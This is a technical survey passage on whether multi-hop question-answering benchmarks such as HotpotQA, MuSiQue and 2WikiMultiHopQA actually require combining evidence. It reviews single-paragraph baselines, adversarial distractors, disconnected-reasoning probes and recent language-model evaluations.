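Accuracy is a crude measure of how much the context contributes, because it doesn't change if the passages make a model more confident in an answer it would have chosen anyway. *Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information* (Ethayarajh, Choi and Swayamdipta, 2021) proposes measuring the contribution in bits. The idea comes from *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020), which adapts information theory to models with limited abilities. In the ordinary theory, encrypting a text doesn't reduce its information, because a reader with unlimited computing power could decrypt it, even though the encrypted text is useless to a real model.

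Let *V* be a family of models, such as all the models one can get by fine-tuning BERT. Let *f*[*X*](*Y*) be the probability that model *f* gives to the correct answer *Y* after seeing the input *X*. The remaining uncertainty is the lowest average surprise that any model in the family can achieve:

*H*ᵥ(*Y* | *X*) = min over *f* in *V* of average[ −log₂ *f*[*X*](*Y*) ]

The usable information in *X* is the amount by which seeing it reduces this uncertainty:

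*I*ᵥ(*X* → *Y*) = *H*ᵥ(*Y*) − *H*ᵥ(*Y* | *X*)

Here *H*ᵥ(*Y*) is the uncertainty of a model with an empty input, which can learn only how common each answer is. For a reading test, the more useful quantity is what the passages *D* add for a model that already has the question and candidates *Q*:

*I*ᵥ(*D* → *Y* | *Q*) = *H*ᵥ(*Y* | *Q*) − *H*ᵥ(*Y* | *Q*, *D*)

Estimating it takes two trained models, one without the passages and one with them. For each new question, one takes the probability each model gives to the correct answer and converts it to bits. Suppose a test has four questions with four candidates each:

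| Question | Probability without passages | Probability with passages | Bits without | Bits with | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.32 | 0.68 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 2.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 1.00 | 2.00 | −1.00 |
| Average | | | 1.08 | 0.91 | 0.17 |

If a wrong candidate gets the highest probability wherever the correct one has 0.25, both models answer three out of four questions correctly, so the passages don't improve accuracy. They still add 0.17 bits on average, which combines gains on two questions with a loss on one.

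Ethayarajh and colleagues measured how much information about the label BERT can extract from SNLI's sentence pairs. Averaged over the three labels, which are about equally common, the premise and hypothesis together provide 1.19 bits out of a possible 1.58. The hypothesis alone provides 0.57 bits and the premise alone provides none. The premise therefore adds about 0.62 bits once BERT has the hypothesis. This is slightly more than half of the 1.19 bits, although a hypothesis-only BERT gets about 70% of the labels right.

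The code words of Feng and colleagues have the same structure in an extreme form. For a family of models that can consider the two letters jointly, either letter alone provides 0 bits, and the second letter then adds all 1.58. A model that gives each letter its own score for each label and adds the scores gets 0 bits even from both letters, because every letter occurs equally often with every label. The amount of usable information therefore depends on the family of models, and a stronger family may be able to use text that a weaker one cannot.

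The measure also does not distinguish reading from a shortcut that uses both parts of the input. BERT keeps about 94% of its usable information on SNLI when the words are shuffled. *Data Checklist* (Zhang, Behzad and colleagues, 2024) gave T5 only the words shared by the premise and the hypothesis, which provided 0.289 bits, compared with 0.969 for the complete text. A hypothesis-only baseline cannot detect that clue, because finding the shared words requires both sentences.

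Zhang and colleagues turn such comparisons into a list of tests that a dataset can pass or fail. One test takes a suspicious feature as given and checks whether the rest of the input adds more information than a small threshold. A multi-hop version could take the question and a single passage as given and measure how many bits the other passages add.

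## HotpotQA read one sentence or one paragraph at a time

A simpler way to test whether the other passages matter is to use a model that can read only one at a time. Researchers have done this mainly on HotpotQA, with models that process each sentence or paragraph separately. Although these models can't combine passages, in 2019 one came within 3 points of the best published score.

### Two paragraphs and eight distractors

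Yang and colleagues showed crowd workers pairs of opening paragraphs from Wikipedia articles and asked them to write questions that required both. In about three quarters of the pairs, one article linked to the other, which led to bridge questions like the one about Radiohead's singer. The other pairs covered two things of the same kind and led to comparison questions, such as whether Michael Jordan or Kobe Bryant played for more NBA teams.

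A search program later added eight distractors to each question. It picked other Wikipedia paragraphs that closely matched the question's words and word pairs, giving more weight to rare ones. The workers never saw these paragraphs, so they couldn't check whether the right answer stood out among them.

Yang and colleagues tried to keep easy questions out of the validation and test sets. They moved 18,089 questions into the training data because the workers who wrote them mostly produced questions that needed only one paragraph. They moved another 56,814 because their own model answered them correctly with high confidence. In a sample of 100 questions from the validation and test sets, they judged that one paragraph was enough for only about 6.

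### Finding the answer sentence

Chen and Durrett built two networks that compare each sentence separately with the question and pick the one with the highest score. The choice counts as correct if the sentence contains the answer. The simpler network compresses each sentence into one vector before comparing it with the question. The other, based on BiDAF, compares the sentence and the question word by word.

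| Method | HotpotQA | WikiHop | SQuAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random sentence | 5.4% | 6.5% | 22.1% |
| Simple network | 45.4% | 60.9% | 70.0% |
| BiDAF-based network | 57.2% | 66.1% | 88.0% |

Shared words explain some of this success. In the question about the Oberoi family's hotel company, a reader is supposed to use one sentence to link the family to the Oberoi Group and another to learn that the group's head office is in Delhi. But the second sentence shares "Oberoi", "hotel company" and "head office" with the question, so a model can find it without the first.

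The percentages overstate how many questions a model could answer this way, because finding the right sentence is easier than giving the answer. Chen and Durrett acknowledge that some HotpotQA sentences contain several plausible answers and that a reader needs other text to choose between them, but they believe these sentences are a minority. On WikiHop, the chosen sentence may not support the answer. In the Mumbai question, for example, the sentence about the Arabian Sea would count as correct because it mentions India.

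For the same reason, BiDAF++'s lower score with access to all the text means little. It gave the exact answer to 42.5% of HotpotQA questions, but it had to produce the answer, not just a sentence containing it.

### Answering from one paragraph

Min, Wallace and colleagues (2019), in *Compositional Questions Do Not Necessitate Multi-hop Reasoning*, removed this difficulty with a model that has to answer. Their single-paragraph BERT works in three steps:

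1. BERT reads the question together with one paragraph. It proposes a span as the answer and produces four scores, for "the answer is this span", "yes", "no" and "this paragraph has no answer".
2. The model repeats this for each of the ten paragraphs, without carrying anything over.
3. It chooses the paragraph with the lowest "no answer" score and outputs whichever of the other three options scored highest there.

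The paragraphs interact only in the last step, which compares ten numbers. The model still scored 67.1 F1 on the validation set. Yang and colleagues' baseline, which reads all ten paragraphs together, scored 58.3 on the same set. The best system on the public leaderboard in March 2019 scored 69.8 on the test set.

Min and colleagues ran a similar test on people, using 200 bridge questions. Graduate students in language processing who saw all ten paragraphs scored 87.4 F1. Another group saw nine, without the supporting paragraph that leads to the answer paragraph, and scored 82.1. People scored about 5 points lower without half of the evidence. Some of them may have already known the missing fact. Anyone who knows that Thom Yorke sings in Radiohead needs only the paragraph with Yorke's date of birth to say when Radiohead's singer was born.

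Comparison questions were much harder to answer from one paragraph. Min and colleagues sorted them with automatic rules:

| What the question requires | Example | Share | Model's F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both paragraphs | Who was born first, Arthur Conan Doyle or Penelope Lively? | 45% | 54.5 |
| Both, depending on the facts | Are Hot Rod and the Memory of Our People both magazines? | 36% | 56.2 |
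| One paragraph | Which writer was from England, Henry Roth or Robert Erskine Childers? | 17% | 70.5 |

Most of these questions have two possible answers, so a score of about 55 is close to guessing. The second question needs both paragraphs only if the first paragraph is about a magazine. For the third, a paragraph on either writer is enough. Yang and colleagues had noticed this problem while designing the dataset and added yes/no questions, such as whether two bands come from the same country, because "Is Iron Maiden or AC/DC from the UK?" requires only one article.

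Comparison questions make up about a fifth of the validation set and contribute roughly 12 of the model's 67 points, many of them from lucky guesses. Most of the evidence that HotpotQA doesn't require several paragraphs comes from the bridge questions.

### Why one paragraph is often enough

Min and colleagues examined 100 bridge questions by hand, along with all ten paragraphs for each:

| Category | Number | Example |
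|---|---|---|
| Multi-hop | 27 | Ralph Hefferline was a psychology professor at a university in what city? |
| Weak distractors | 35 | What government position did the woman who played Corliss Archer in *Kiss and Tell* hold? |
| Redundant evidence | 26 | Which industrialist, known as the father of modern American shipbuilding, founded Kaiser Ventures? |
| Simple question | 8 | When was Poison's album "Shut Up, Make Love" released? |
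| Wrong or ambiguous answer | 4 | – |

The Hefferline question needs two paragraphs because the distractors mention several other universities. In the Corliss Archer question, only one of the ten paragraphs is about an actress with a government position, so a reader can answer without identifying the film. Kaiser Ventures had a single founder, so a reader can ignore the part of the question about shipbuilding, whatever the distractors are.

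One question shows why the distractors are often weak. It asks for the former name of the animal that the Réserve Naturelle Lomako Yokokala exists to protect. One supporting paragraph describes the reserve, which protects bonobos in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, and the other describes the bonobo, "formerly called the pygmy chimpanzee". The search for distractors matched the French words in the question and returned nature reserves in France, Guadeloupe and Saint Barthélemy, a wildlife refuge in Louisiana, two small islands and a French village known for its fossils. These all resemble the reserve rather than the bonobo, so the only paragraph about an animal contains the answer.

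Many bridge questions probably have the same weakness. The question has to name the starting point but doesn't have to name the bridge entity, so a search using the question's words finds more competing paragraphs for the first step than for the last step, which contains the answer.

In another test, Min and colleagues kept only five words of each question, starting from the question word. The nature reserve question becomes "What is the former name", which doesn't mention the reserve or the animal. Single-paragraph BERT still scored 52.1 F1, 15 points lower than with full questions. When Sugawara and colleagues kept only the question word, BERT scored 15.0. Much of the useful information therefore seems to be in the few words that specify what kind of answer to look for.

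The 6% estimate from Yang and colleagues is closer to these results than it looks. They counted questions whose answer could be established from one of the two supporting paragraphs, which is close to the category of simple questions (8%) and perhaps includes part of the category with redundant evidence. They did not count questions where a reader can guess the answer because nothing else in the ten paragraphs fits. The broader count by Min and colleagues is more relevant for judging a benchmark score, since a model gets the same credit for guessing by elimination as for establishing the answer.

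### Choosing harder distractors

Stronger distractors should fix the largest of these categories. Min and colleagues retrieved 50 paragraphs for each question and kept the eight that single-paragraph BERT scored as most likely to contain the answer. In a stricter version, they first discarded paragraphs about a different type of subject from the supporting paragraphs, such as a place instead of a person. The table gives the model's F1.

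| Distractors in the test | Trained with original distractors | Trained with adversarial distractors |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 67.1 | 59.1 |
| Adversarial | 46.8 | 60.1 |
| Adversarial, matching type | 40.7 | 58.4 |

The second column shows that the new distractors mostly didn't force models to use both paragraphs, although the first column suggests they did. The retrained model still reads one paragraph at a time, so none of its 60.1 F1 can come from combining them. Min and colleagues had picked distractors that exploited one model's mistakes, and after retraining the model no longer made many of those mistakes.

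Using far more distractors didn't solve the problem either. With 500 retrieved paragraphs plus the two supporting ones, single-paragraph BERT scored 53.1 F1. Without the supporting ones, it scored 39.1, about the same as with only ten retrieved paragraphs (38.4). Programs that have to search all of Wikipedia therefore score low partly because the search misses supporting paragraphs. For the nature reserve question, the search missed the paragraph about bonobos because the question doesn't contain the word "bonobos".

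In *Avoiding Reasoning Shortcuts*, Jiang and Bansal (2019) wrote new distractors instead of searching for them. They had found that 26 of 50 bridge questions contained a shortcut, meaning that a few words of the question were enough to find the answer. One question asks for the headquarters of a company that employed the singer Sachin Warrier. The company is Tata Consultancy Services, and its article includes the phrase "Headquartered in Mumbai". No distractor mentions a headquarters, so a model can find Mumbai without learning where Warrier worked.

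Jiang and Bansal's method, AddDoc, copies the article that contains the answer, then replaces the answer with a similar word and the title with a random one. Mumbai becomes Delhi, and Tata Consultancy Services becomes "Valencia Street Circuit Limited". A model that only looks for a headquarters now finds two cities. A model that identifies Warrier's employer can still rule out Delhi, because he never worked for the company in the fake article. Jiang and Bansal checked 50 altered questions and found none where the fake articles made a second answer valid.

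They replaced ordinary distractors with four such articles for each article containing the answer, and left comparison questions unchanged. They tested one network that processes the question once and another that processes it twice, focusing on different words each time. They trained each with and without the sentences that crowd workers had marked as evidence. The table gives exact-match scores.

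| Model | Ordinary training, ordinary test | Ordinary training, fake articles in test | Fake articles in both |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step | 42.3 | 26.7 | 37.7 |
| One step, marked evidence | 43.1 | 34.0 | 44.7 |
| Two steps | 47.7 | 34.7 | 40.7 |
| Two steps, marked evidence | 46.4 | 32.3 | 46.9 |

The one-step network's score fell by almost 16 points when the fake articles were added. In 96.3% of the questions it newly got wrong, its answer overlapped a fake article. This is good evidence that the network had been matching words. Unlike the models in the single-paragraph results, it could have connected the articles, because it reads all the text together despite being called a single-hop baseline.

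For the same reason, the model's recovery after retraining is hard to interpret. It may have learned to connect the articles or to recognize fake ones. Jiang and Bansal removed one sign of a fake, a random title that appears nowhere else in the context, by also adding the real article with that title. There could be other signs they didn't remove.

Some questions can be answered from a single article, whatever distractors are added. One asks who produced Jennifer Kent's directorial debut, and the article on *The Babadook* states both that it was her debut and who produced it.

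### Splitting the evidence

Models that read one sentence or one paragraph at a time can do well on HotpotQA without connecting passages. In *Is Multihop QA in DIRE Condition?*, Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2020) tried to estimate how much ordinary models actually do this. Their test targets disconnected reasoning, where a model handles each piece of evidence separately and never uses one to select or interpret another.

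Their example is a question about which country gained independence when the Cold War started. The supporting facts are that the Cold War started in 1947 and that India gained independence the same year. A model that connects these facts uses the year in the first to find the second. But if India is the only country in the context with a date of independence, a model can choose it without knowing when the Cold War started.

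To detect this, Trivedi and colleagues run the model twice, each time with part of the evidence missing:

1. They remove the Cold War fact. The model answers "India" with, say, 80% confidence.
2. They put it back and remove the fact about India. The model gives some other answer with 30% confidence.
3. They keep the more confident answer, which is "India".

The final answer is correct although the model never had both facts at once. In general, let *C* be the context, *S* the set of supporting facts, and *A* and *B* two non-empty parts that together make up *S* without overlapping. The model *M* gives an answer and a confidence score for each incomplete context. It meets the condition for disconnected reasoning on a question *Q* if, for some way of dividing *S*:

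the more confident of *M*(*Q*, *C* without *A*) and *M*(*Q*, *C* without *B*) is the correct answer

There is only one way to divide two facts, and there are three ways to divide three. If any division works, the model counts as able to answer the question by disconnected reasoning. On HotpotQA, Trivedi and colleagues treated each of the two supporting paragraphs as one fact.

A high score on this probe isn't quite what they needed, because a model may get a question right with incomplete evidence and wrong with the full context. They therefore used a conditional score, which takes the lower of the two results for each question:

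conditional score = average over questions of min(F1 with full context, F1 on the probe)

Suppose a model gets these results on four questions:

| Question | Full context | Probe | Lower of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 0.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| Average | 0.625 | 0.75 | 0.375 |

Subtracting the probe average from the full-context average would give a negative number. The conditional score attributes 0.375 of the model's 0.625 to disconnected reasoning. The remaining 0.25 comes entirely from question 2.

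Trivedi and colleagues applied this to XLNet, a 2019 language model that can take in all ten paragraphs at once. Subtracting the conditional score left only 17.5 of its 71.9 F1. A much simpler network based on GloVe vectors scored 60.2 F1 but had about the same amount left after the subtraction. By this measure, almost all of XLNet's improvement over the simpler network came from better disconnected reasoning.

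Removing a paragraph also makes the input unfamiliar, as shuffling the text does. To limit this effect, Trivedi and colleagues repeated the test after briefly training the models on 1% and on 5% of the incomplete examples. They averaged these two results with the original one, and the three differed little. They also trained a version of XLNet that reads one paragraph at a time. Its score on the probe was almost the same as its ordinary score, as expected for a model that can't connect information from different paragraphs.

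That single-paragraph XLNet scored 67.4 F1, only 4.5 points below the full model. This gap estimates how much this kind of model gains on HotpotQA from being able to connect paragraphs. The 17.5-point drop is what the full model loses when it can't see both paragraphs together, including on questions that a model trained to read them separately would get right.

Even so, 17.5 is only a rough estimate of how much XLNet connects facts. It could be too low, because a model that can answer without the Cold War fact may still use that fact when it is available. Srikanth and Rudinger raised the same objection to partial-input baselines. Trivedi and colleagues concede that the probe penalizes a model that has already learned when the Cold War began and correctly connects that date to the text. The estimate could also be too high, because a model may fail on an incomplete context for other reasons,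 such as assigning high confidence to a wrong answer. A model that needs both paragraphs may also be combining them by a superficial pattern.

Asking models to identify their evidence doesn't prevent disconnected reasoning. For this task, the probe combines the paragraphs or sentences the model selects from the two incomplete contexts. After training on such contexts, XLNet identified the supporting paragraphs with 91.2 F1 and the supporting sentences with 75.7.

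### Making the missing evidence matter

A model that treats each fact separately behaves the same way towards one fact whether or not the other is there. Trivedi and colleagues used this to build a harder test from the same questions. Each question now comes in three versions, and the model must also decide whether the context is sufficient for an answer:

| Removed from the context | Correct output |
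|---|---|
| The Cold War paragraph | Insufficient |
| The India paragraph | Insufficient |
| One distractor | Sufficient; India |

Removing a distractor from the third version keeps all three the same length. A model gets its ordinary F1 on the third version if it labels all three correctly, and zero on the question otherwise.

Suppose the Cold War paragraph is missing, but another paragraph says that a different war began in 1950. A model that uses disconnected reasoning may find that war and India's independence and treat the context as sufficient. A model that connects the two would detect that the years don't match.

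The researchers trained XLNet on incomplete contexts to measure how much of each test disconnected reasoning can solve. It scored 59.8 F1 on the original questions and 40.7 on the transformed ones, a drop of 19 points. They describe these figures as upper estimates, but the single-paragraph XLNet scored higher on both, with 67.4 and 44.1. The drop is similar for the two models, and both sets of scores indicate that a good part of the new test still doesn't require connecting paragraphs. The single-paragraph model calls a context sufficient if it finds two paragraphs that each look relevant.

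Requiring three correct labels might lower scores even if the labels had nothing to do with reasoning. To test this, the researchers made three copies of each question, removed a different distractor from each, and required correct answers on all three. XLNet's scores barely changed. They also had people check 115 of the original questions and found only 2 where a distractor could replace a supporting paragraph, too few to explain the drop.

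Removing a supporting paragraph also makes the context less similar to the question, and a model could detect this without following any chain of reasoning. Han, Kang and colleagues (2026) found in *ChainCheck* that a classifier using only surface features could usually tell such contexts from complete ones in another multi-hop dataset.

The transformation reduced disconnected reasoning more than Jiang and Bansal's fake articles did. When scored on the answer and supporting sentences together, XLNet trained on incomplete contexts reached 47 F1 on the data with fake articles, 36 on the transformed data and 33 on data with both changes.

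### The same tests on language models

Large language models usually answer HotpotQA questions without training on the dataset. In *Seemingly Plausible Distractors in Multi-Hop Reasoning*, Bhuiya, Schlegel and Winkler (2024) tested whether these models need the evidence more than earlier models did.

Llama-2-13B, a language model from Meta, scored 68.7 F1 on ordinary HotpotQA questions and 44.2 on questions where the supporting paragraph that leads to the answer was missing. Bhuiya and colleagues conclude that the model exploits shortcuts in the dataset, but it may also have learned the missing facts during training. The two scores come from different samples, so they don't give a conditional score like XLNet's.

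AddDoc's fake articles did not hurt performance. Llama-2-13B scored 50.3 F1 without them and 51.7 with them, and two larger models also did at least as well with them as without. These models were evidently not relying on the simple word matching that Jiang and Bansal found in their own models.

Bhuiya and colleagues therefore had GPT-4 write more convincing distractors. For example, one question is how many people the arena where the Lewiston Maineiacs played their home games can seat. In one fake paragraph, the team held its *playoff* games at the Maple Leaf Arena, and in another, that arena has 4,500 seats, so the two form a complete chain to a wrong answer. Such distractors lowered GPT-3.5's F1 from 77.2 to 52.7, and four of them lowered GPT-4's by 14 points.

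This is a different failure from disconnected reasoning. A model that answers "4,500" may well have combined two paragraphs, but the wrong two. Fake paragraphs that formed a chain lowered three open models' scores more than unconnected ones did, which would be surprising if the models never connected paragraphs. Llama-2-13B, for example, lost 15.2 points with chained fake paragraphs and 7.0 with unconnected ones. For GPT-3.5, the unconnected ones lowered the score slightly more.

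In 2026, Tao and colleagues tested DeepSeek V4 Flash, Gemini 3.6 Flash and Qwen 3.7 Max on 300 HotpotQA questions, deleting one piece of supporting evidence at a time. As a control, they deleted irrelevant text of similar length. On average, the three models answered 81.2% of the questions correctly with the full context, 81.5% in the control and 69.7% with one piece of evidence missing.

Their main measure, the Behavioral Necessity Rate, is the share of deletions after which a model no longer answers correctly. It covers only questions the model answered correctly with the full context, with each question weighted equally. On HotpotQA the rate was 16.6%, so about five times out of six the models still answered correctly without a piece of evidence that was supposed to be necessary.

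This rate isn't directly comparable with the result for XLNet. Suppose a model can answer a question without the first supporting paragraph but not without the second, which contains the answer. Trivedi and colleagues would count the question as fully solvable by disconnected reasoning if the model was more confident in the correct answer than in its other answer, but the necessity rate would be 50%.

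The comparison also suggests that shortcuts in the text are not the main explanation. If one of two deletions removes the only mention of the answer, a model that relies on the text alone must fail at least half the time. Some answers occur in both paragraphs, and models can guess on comparison questions, but these exceptions probably don't explain a failure rate as low as 16.6%. The models must often have answered from what they learned in training, which is one of the possibilities Tao and colleagues mention.

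They ran the same test on 300 questions with the distractors of Bhuiya and colleagues. With all the evidence, the models answered 87.8% correctly, so false chains are much less of a problem for them than for GPT-3.5. With a piece of evidence missing, accuracy fell to 44.8%, and the necessity rate was 48.9%. The true evidence seems to matter more when the context also supports a wrong answer. For example, without the paragraph on the Maineiacs' real arena, a model that might have recalled or guessed its capacity can instead take the wrong figure, 4,500, from the text.

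## MuSiQue, a benchmark built to block shortcuts

Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2022) built *MuSiQue*, a dataset of 24,814 questions with two to four hops, by combining single-hop questions. This let them test every link in a chain before anyone wrote the final question. Jiang and Bansal's fake articles and the missing-paragraph test, by contrast, were attempts to repair questions that crowd workers had already written.

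### Building a chain

MuSiQue is built from five collections of single-hop questions about Wikipedia text, including SQuAD. Each question comes with an answer and a paragraph. Two questions can form a chain if the answer to the first is a named entity that the second mentions, the answer to the second does not occur in the first, and their paragraphs differ. Longer chains combine several such pairs, and some branch.

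One of the examples that Trivedi and colleagues give is "What currency is used where Billy Giles died?":

| Step | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | At what location did Billy Giles die? | Belfast |
| 2 | What part of the UK is Belfast located in? | Northern Ireland |
| 3 | What is the unit of currency in Northern Ireland? | pound sterling |

Crowd workers saw the steps, checked that linked names referred to the same thing, and wrote the final question, which mentions neither Belfast nor Northern Ireland.

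Adding steps to a question does not by itself stop a model from skipping them. Suppose a model gets each step right with probability *p*, independently of the others, and can answer the last step without the earlier ones with probability *r*. Working through all *k* steps succeeds with probability *p*ᵏ, while skipping to the last succeeds with probability *r*, regardless of *k*. If *p* is 0.9 and *r* is 0.7, working through the steps succeeds 81% of the time on two hops, 73% on three and 66% on four, so on four hops the model does better by skipping, which succeeds 70% of the time. MuSiQue's builders therefore had to make *r* small.

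### Testing each link

They wanted every question to meet two conditions for a strong model *M*. Let *q*ᵢ be a step, *a*ᵢ its answer, and *a*ⱼ the earlier answer that *q*ᵢ mentions:

*M*(*q*ᵢ with *a*ⱼ hidden, context) ≠ *a*ᵢ, for every link

*M*(*q*ᵢ, no context) ≠ *a*ᵢ, for every step

To apply these conditions, they trained pairs of Longformer-Large networks, language models for long texts, and tested them on questions held out from training:

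1. The networks answer the first question of a pair without a paragraph. It passes if their average score is below 50 F1.
2. They answer the second question with the linking name hidden, given its paragraph and nine distractors. It passes if they average at most 25 F1, or at most 75 F1 if they also fail to identify the right paragraph consistently.

In the example, the second test would use the question "What part of the UK is ___ located in?" If the networks can still answer "Northern Ireland", the link to Belfast is unnecessary and the builders discard the pair.

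About 74.5% of the first questions passed the filter, but only 26.5% of the second questions did. Most ordinary questions evidently contain enough detail to be answered even with a name missing, so joining them without a check would produce many questions like HotpotQA's. Without the filter, a single-paragraph model's score rose from 32.0 to 59.2 F1. That comparison is slightly uneven because a language model, rather than crowd workers, wrote the unfiltered questions.

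Min and colleagues had found that when they retrained a model, distractors chosen to fool it stopped working. MuSiQue's filter held up better. If the filter used networks trained on the finished dataset, 79.0% of the second questions in the validation set would still pass it. Those networks could now answer the other fifth without the linking name.

The filter has a larger gap in screening out questions that can be answered from prior knowledge. For simplicity, the builders ran the no-paragraph test only on questions that lead to another one, so the last question in a chain never had to pass it. A model that has worked out that Giles died in Northern Ireland can supply the currency from memory. Even where the test applies, it measures only what Longformer knew. The question about Belfast leads to another, so the networks must have done badly on it without a paragraph, though many people could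 answer it without one.

### Distractors and the split

Each question comes with 20 paragraphs. To find distractors, the builders searched with the words of all the single-hop questions, leaving out the intermediate answers. For the Giles question, the search terms include "unit of currency", so the search can return other paragraphs that seem to answer the last step. HotpotQA's search used only the full multi-hop question, which is why the bonobo paragraph had no plausible alternatives about other animals.

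MuSiQue's builders searched for distractors only among paragraphs that belonged to other single-hop questions in their collection. When they drew distractors from all of Wikipedia instead, a model that never saw the question could pick out the supporting paragraphs with 66.4 F1, so the distractors must have differed recognizably from the supporting paragraphs.

They also removed questions until no training question overlapped with a validation or test question. They counted two questions as overlapping if both used the same single-hop question, single-hop answer, or supporting paragraph. Removing the overlap mattered even more than the filter. With an ordinary random split, the single-paragraph model scored 85.1 F1, and a model that wasn't shown the question scored 69.5. The scores were probably this high because the dataset reuses questions and answers. It has only 4,132 different final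 answers, and one single-hop question can appear in as many as 100 chains.

### Unanswerable twins

A second version, MuSiQue-Full, adds an unanswerable copy of each question. The builders choose one step at random and assemble 20 paragraphs that don't mention that step's answer. If they choose the first step of the Giles question, none of the paragraphs mention Belfast. As in the harder version of HotpotQA, a model gets credit only if it correctly labels each context as sufficient or insufficient.

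Under this rule, the highest answer F1 on the test set fell from 52.3 to 34.8, and the single-paragraph model's fell from 35.7 to 2.3. A question-only model necessarily scored 0.0, because it receives the same input for both twins, so it gives both the same label and gets one of them wrong. The single-paragraph model has a similar handicap, since the paragraph it selects may well be in both contexts. The near-zero scores therefore reflect the scoring rule as well as the difficulty of the questions.

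### The same tests on three benchmarks

Trivedi and colleagues ran their shortcut tests on MuSiQue, HotpotQA and 2WikiMultiHopQA, training on about 20,000 questions from each. The table shows F1 on the validation sets, except for the human scores, which come from samples of 125 questions.

| | HotpotQA | 2WikiMultiHopQA | MuSiQue |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 84.5 | 83.2 | 78.0 |
| Best model | 74.9 | 79.8 | 49.8 |
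| One paragraph | 64.8 | 60.1 | 32.0 |
| Question only | 19.6 | 27.0 | 4.6 |
| Passages only: answer | 18.4 | 50.1 | 3.4 |
| Passages only: supporting paragraphs | 67.6 | 92.0 | 0.0 |
| Disconnected reasoning | 68.8 | 63.4 | 37.8 |

Every shortcut scores much lower on MuSiQue. The 0.0 for supporting paragraphs is less dramatic than it looks, because the model probably returned none, and returning all 20 would score about 23 F1. With ten paragraphs per question, it scored 34.6, below the roughly 41 from returning all ten, so there is no sign that it could tell which paragraphs were supporting.

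The last row is less reassuring given how hard the dataset is. It comes from a model that selects a few paragraphs and then answers from them. Its ordinary scores were 74.9, 79.5 and 47.3, and disconnected reasoning reaches 92% of the ordinary score on HotpotQA and 80% on each of the other two. MuSiQue lowered the score that shortcuts can reach, but this model may still have gotten much of its score there without connecting facts.

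One system that splits the question into steps and answers them in order scored 57.9 F1 on two-hop questions, 47.9 on three-hop questions and 28.1 on four-hop questions, as one would expect if errors accumulate. A Longformer that answered in one go scored about 42 F1 regardless of the number of hops. This is consistent with a model that often skips to the last step, although it could have other causes.

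### What templates give away

Ho, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) introduced 2WikiMultiHopQA in *Constructing A Multi-hop QA Dataset for Comprehensive Evaluation of Reasoning Steps*. They combined Wikidata facts with opening paragraphs from Wikipedia and generated all 192,606 questions from handwritten templates. Some templates compare two things, such as which of two people lived longer. Others follow a chain, as in "Why did the founder of Versus die?" A third kind relies on one of 28 logical rules, such as that a father's father is a paternal grandfather, and a fourth follows two chains and compares the results.

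Templates make it easy to produce questions that logically need two paragraphs, but they also make the questions predictable. The two kinds of comparison question make up 51% of the dataset, and their answers are yes, no or one of two things named in the question. If the validation set has a similar mix, guessing on these questions alone would give about 25 points, close to the question-only score of 27.0.

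The templates may also explain how a model can reach 50.1 F1 without the question. They cover a limited set of properties for each type of entity, so a model given one paragraph about a film and another about its director can often predict which facts the question will be about. The supporting paragraphs have to contain those facts and, in a chain, the first has to mention the subject of the second. Distractors don't have to meet either requirement, so a model can learn to identify the supporting pair.

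Ho and colleagues concluded that their dataset requires multi-hop reasoning, partly because a single-paragraph BERT scored lower on it (55.9 F1) than on HotpotQA (64.6 F1). But a single-hop model had already averaged 86.7 F1 in cross-validation on all their data. They put the questions that model solved, 80% of the total, into the training set and drew the validation and test sets from the rest. The BERT model was therefore tested on questions that a similar model had already failed.

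### From 2022 to 2026

In the table, people outscored the best model by 28 points on MuSiQue, 10 on HotpotQA and 3 on 2WikiMultiHopQA. The paper's text gives these gaps as about 27, 10 and 5. The human score is based on the most common of three workers' answers. Using the best of the three instead gives 88.6 on MuSiQue.

The gap between models and people has closed. In 2026, Tao and colleagues tested the same three models they had used on HotpotQA on 790 MuSiQue questions, and the models averaged 87.4% accuracy. Accuracy and F1 are different measures, so this doesn't establish an exact lead over people. On smaller samples, the older GPT-4o got 62.6% and DeepSeek R1 got 79.3%.

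Long chains are still harder when a model has to search for its evidence. In *Track, Rank, Crack*, Liu (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.6 search the 20 paragraphs with a tool that returned three at a time. With a method for keeping structured notes, the model gave the exact answer to 66.5% of two-hop questions, 63.7% of three-hop questions and 53.1% of four-hop questions. Without the notes, it gave the exact answer to 42.0% of four-hop questions. F1 is never lower than exact match, so the model's four-hop F1 with notes was at least 53.1, far above the 28.1 of 2022.

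Some of the remaining errors come from flaws in the dataset. Tao and colleagues removed 7 questions from a sample of 80 because the question or its reference answer was defective. One asks for the child of Mahmoud Mirza's father. All nine models they had tried answered "Mahmoud Mirza", which is correct but doesn't match the reference. On the other 73 questions, the three current models averaged 94.9%. *ConRAG* (2026) reports that 312 of 2,066 MuSiQue questions include at least one link that no supporting document states.

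High scores don't show that the models now follow the reasoning chains. When Tao and colleagues removed one supporting paragraph, accuracy fell from 87.4% to 65.4%, while removing irrelevant text made almost no difference. The Behavioral Necessity Rate was 27.4% on MuSiQue, compared with 16.6% on HotpotQA and 17.0% on 2WikiMultiHopQA. So the intended evidence matters more on MuSiQue, but the models could do without a piece of it nearly three times out of four.

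As on HotpotQA, shortcuts in the text can't easily explain such a low rate. If only the last paragraph of each chain contained the answer, a model relying on the text would have a rate of at least about 41%, given a typical mix of two, three and four hops. Other passages sometimes repeat the missing fact. *Diagnosing the Fact-Grounding Gap in Multi-Hop Question Answering* (2026) reports 3,129 steps for which a search missed the annotated paragraph, and a language model judged that the retrieved text still answered 15.0% of them. The setup was different, but the result suggests that duplicates are too rare to account for most of the surviving answers. Stored knowledge is the likelier explanation, and the filter guarded against it only where Longformer had the same knowledge.

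### Documents on both sides of the split

MuSiQue's training and validation sets also overlap. While auditing tests built from edited passages, Han and colleagues found 196 documents that support questions in both sets. These are a small share of the 2,328 validation documents, but some support many questions, so only 1,424 of the 2,417 validation questions (58.9%) share no supporting document with the training set.

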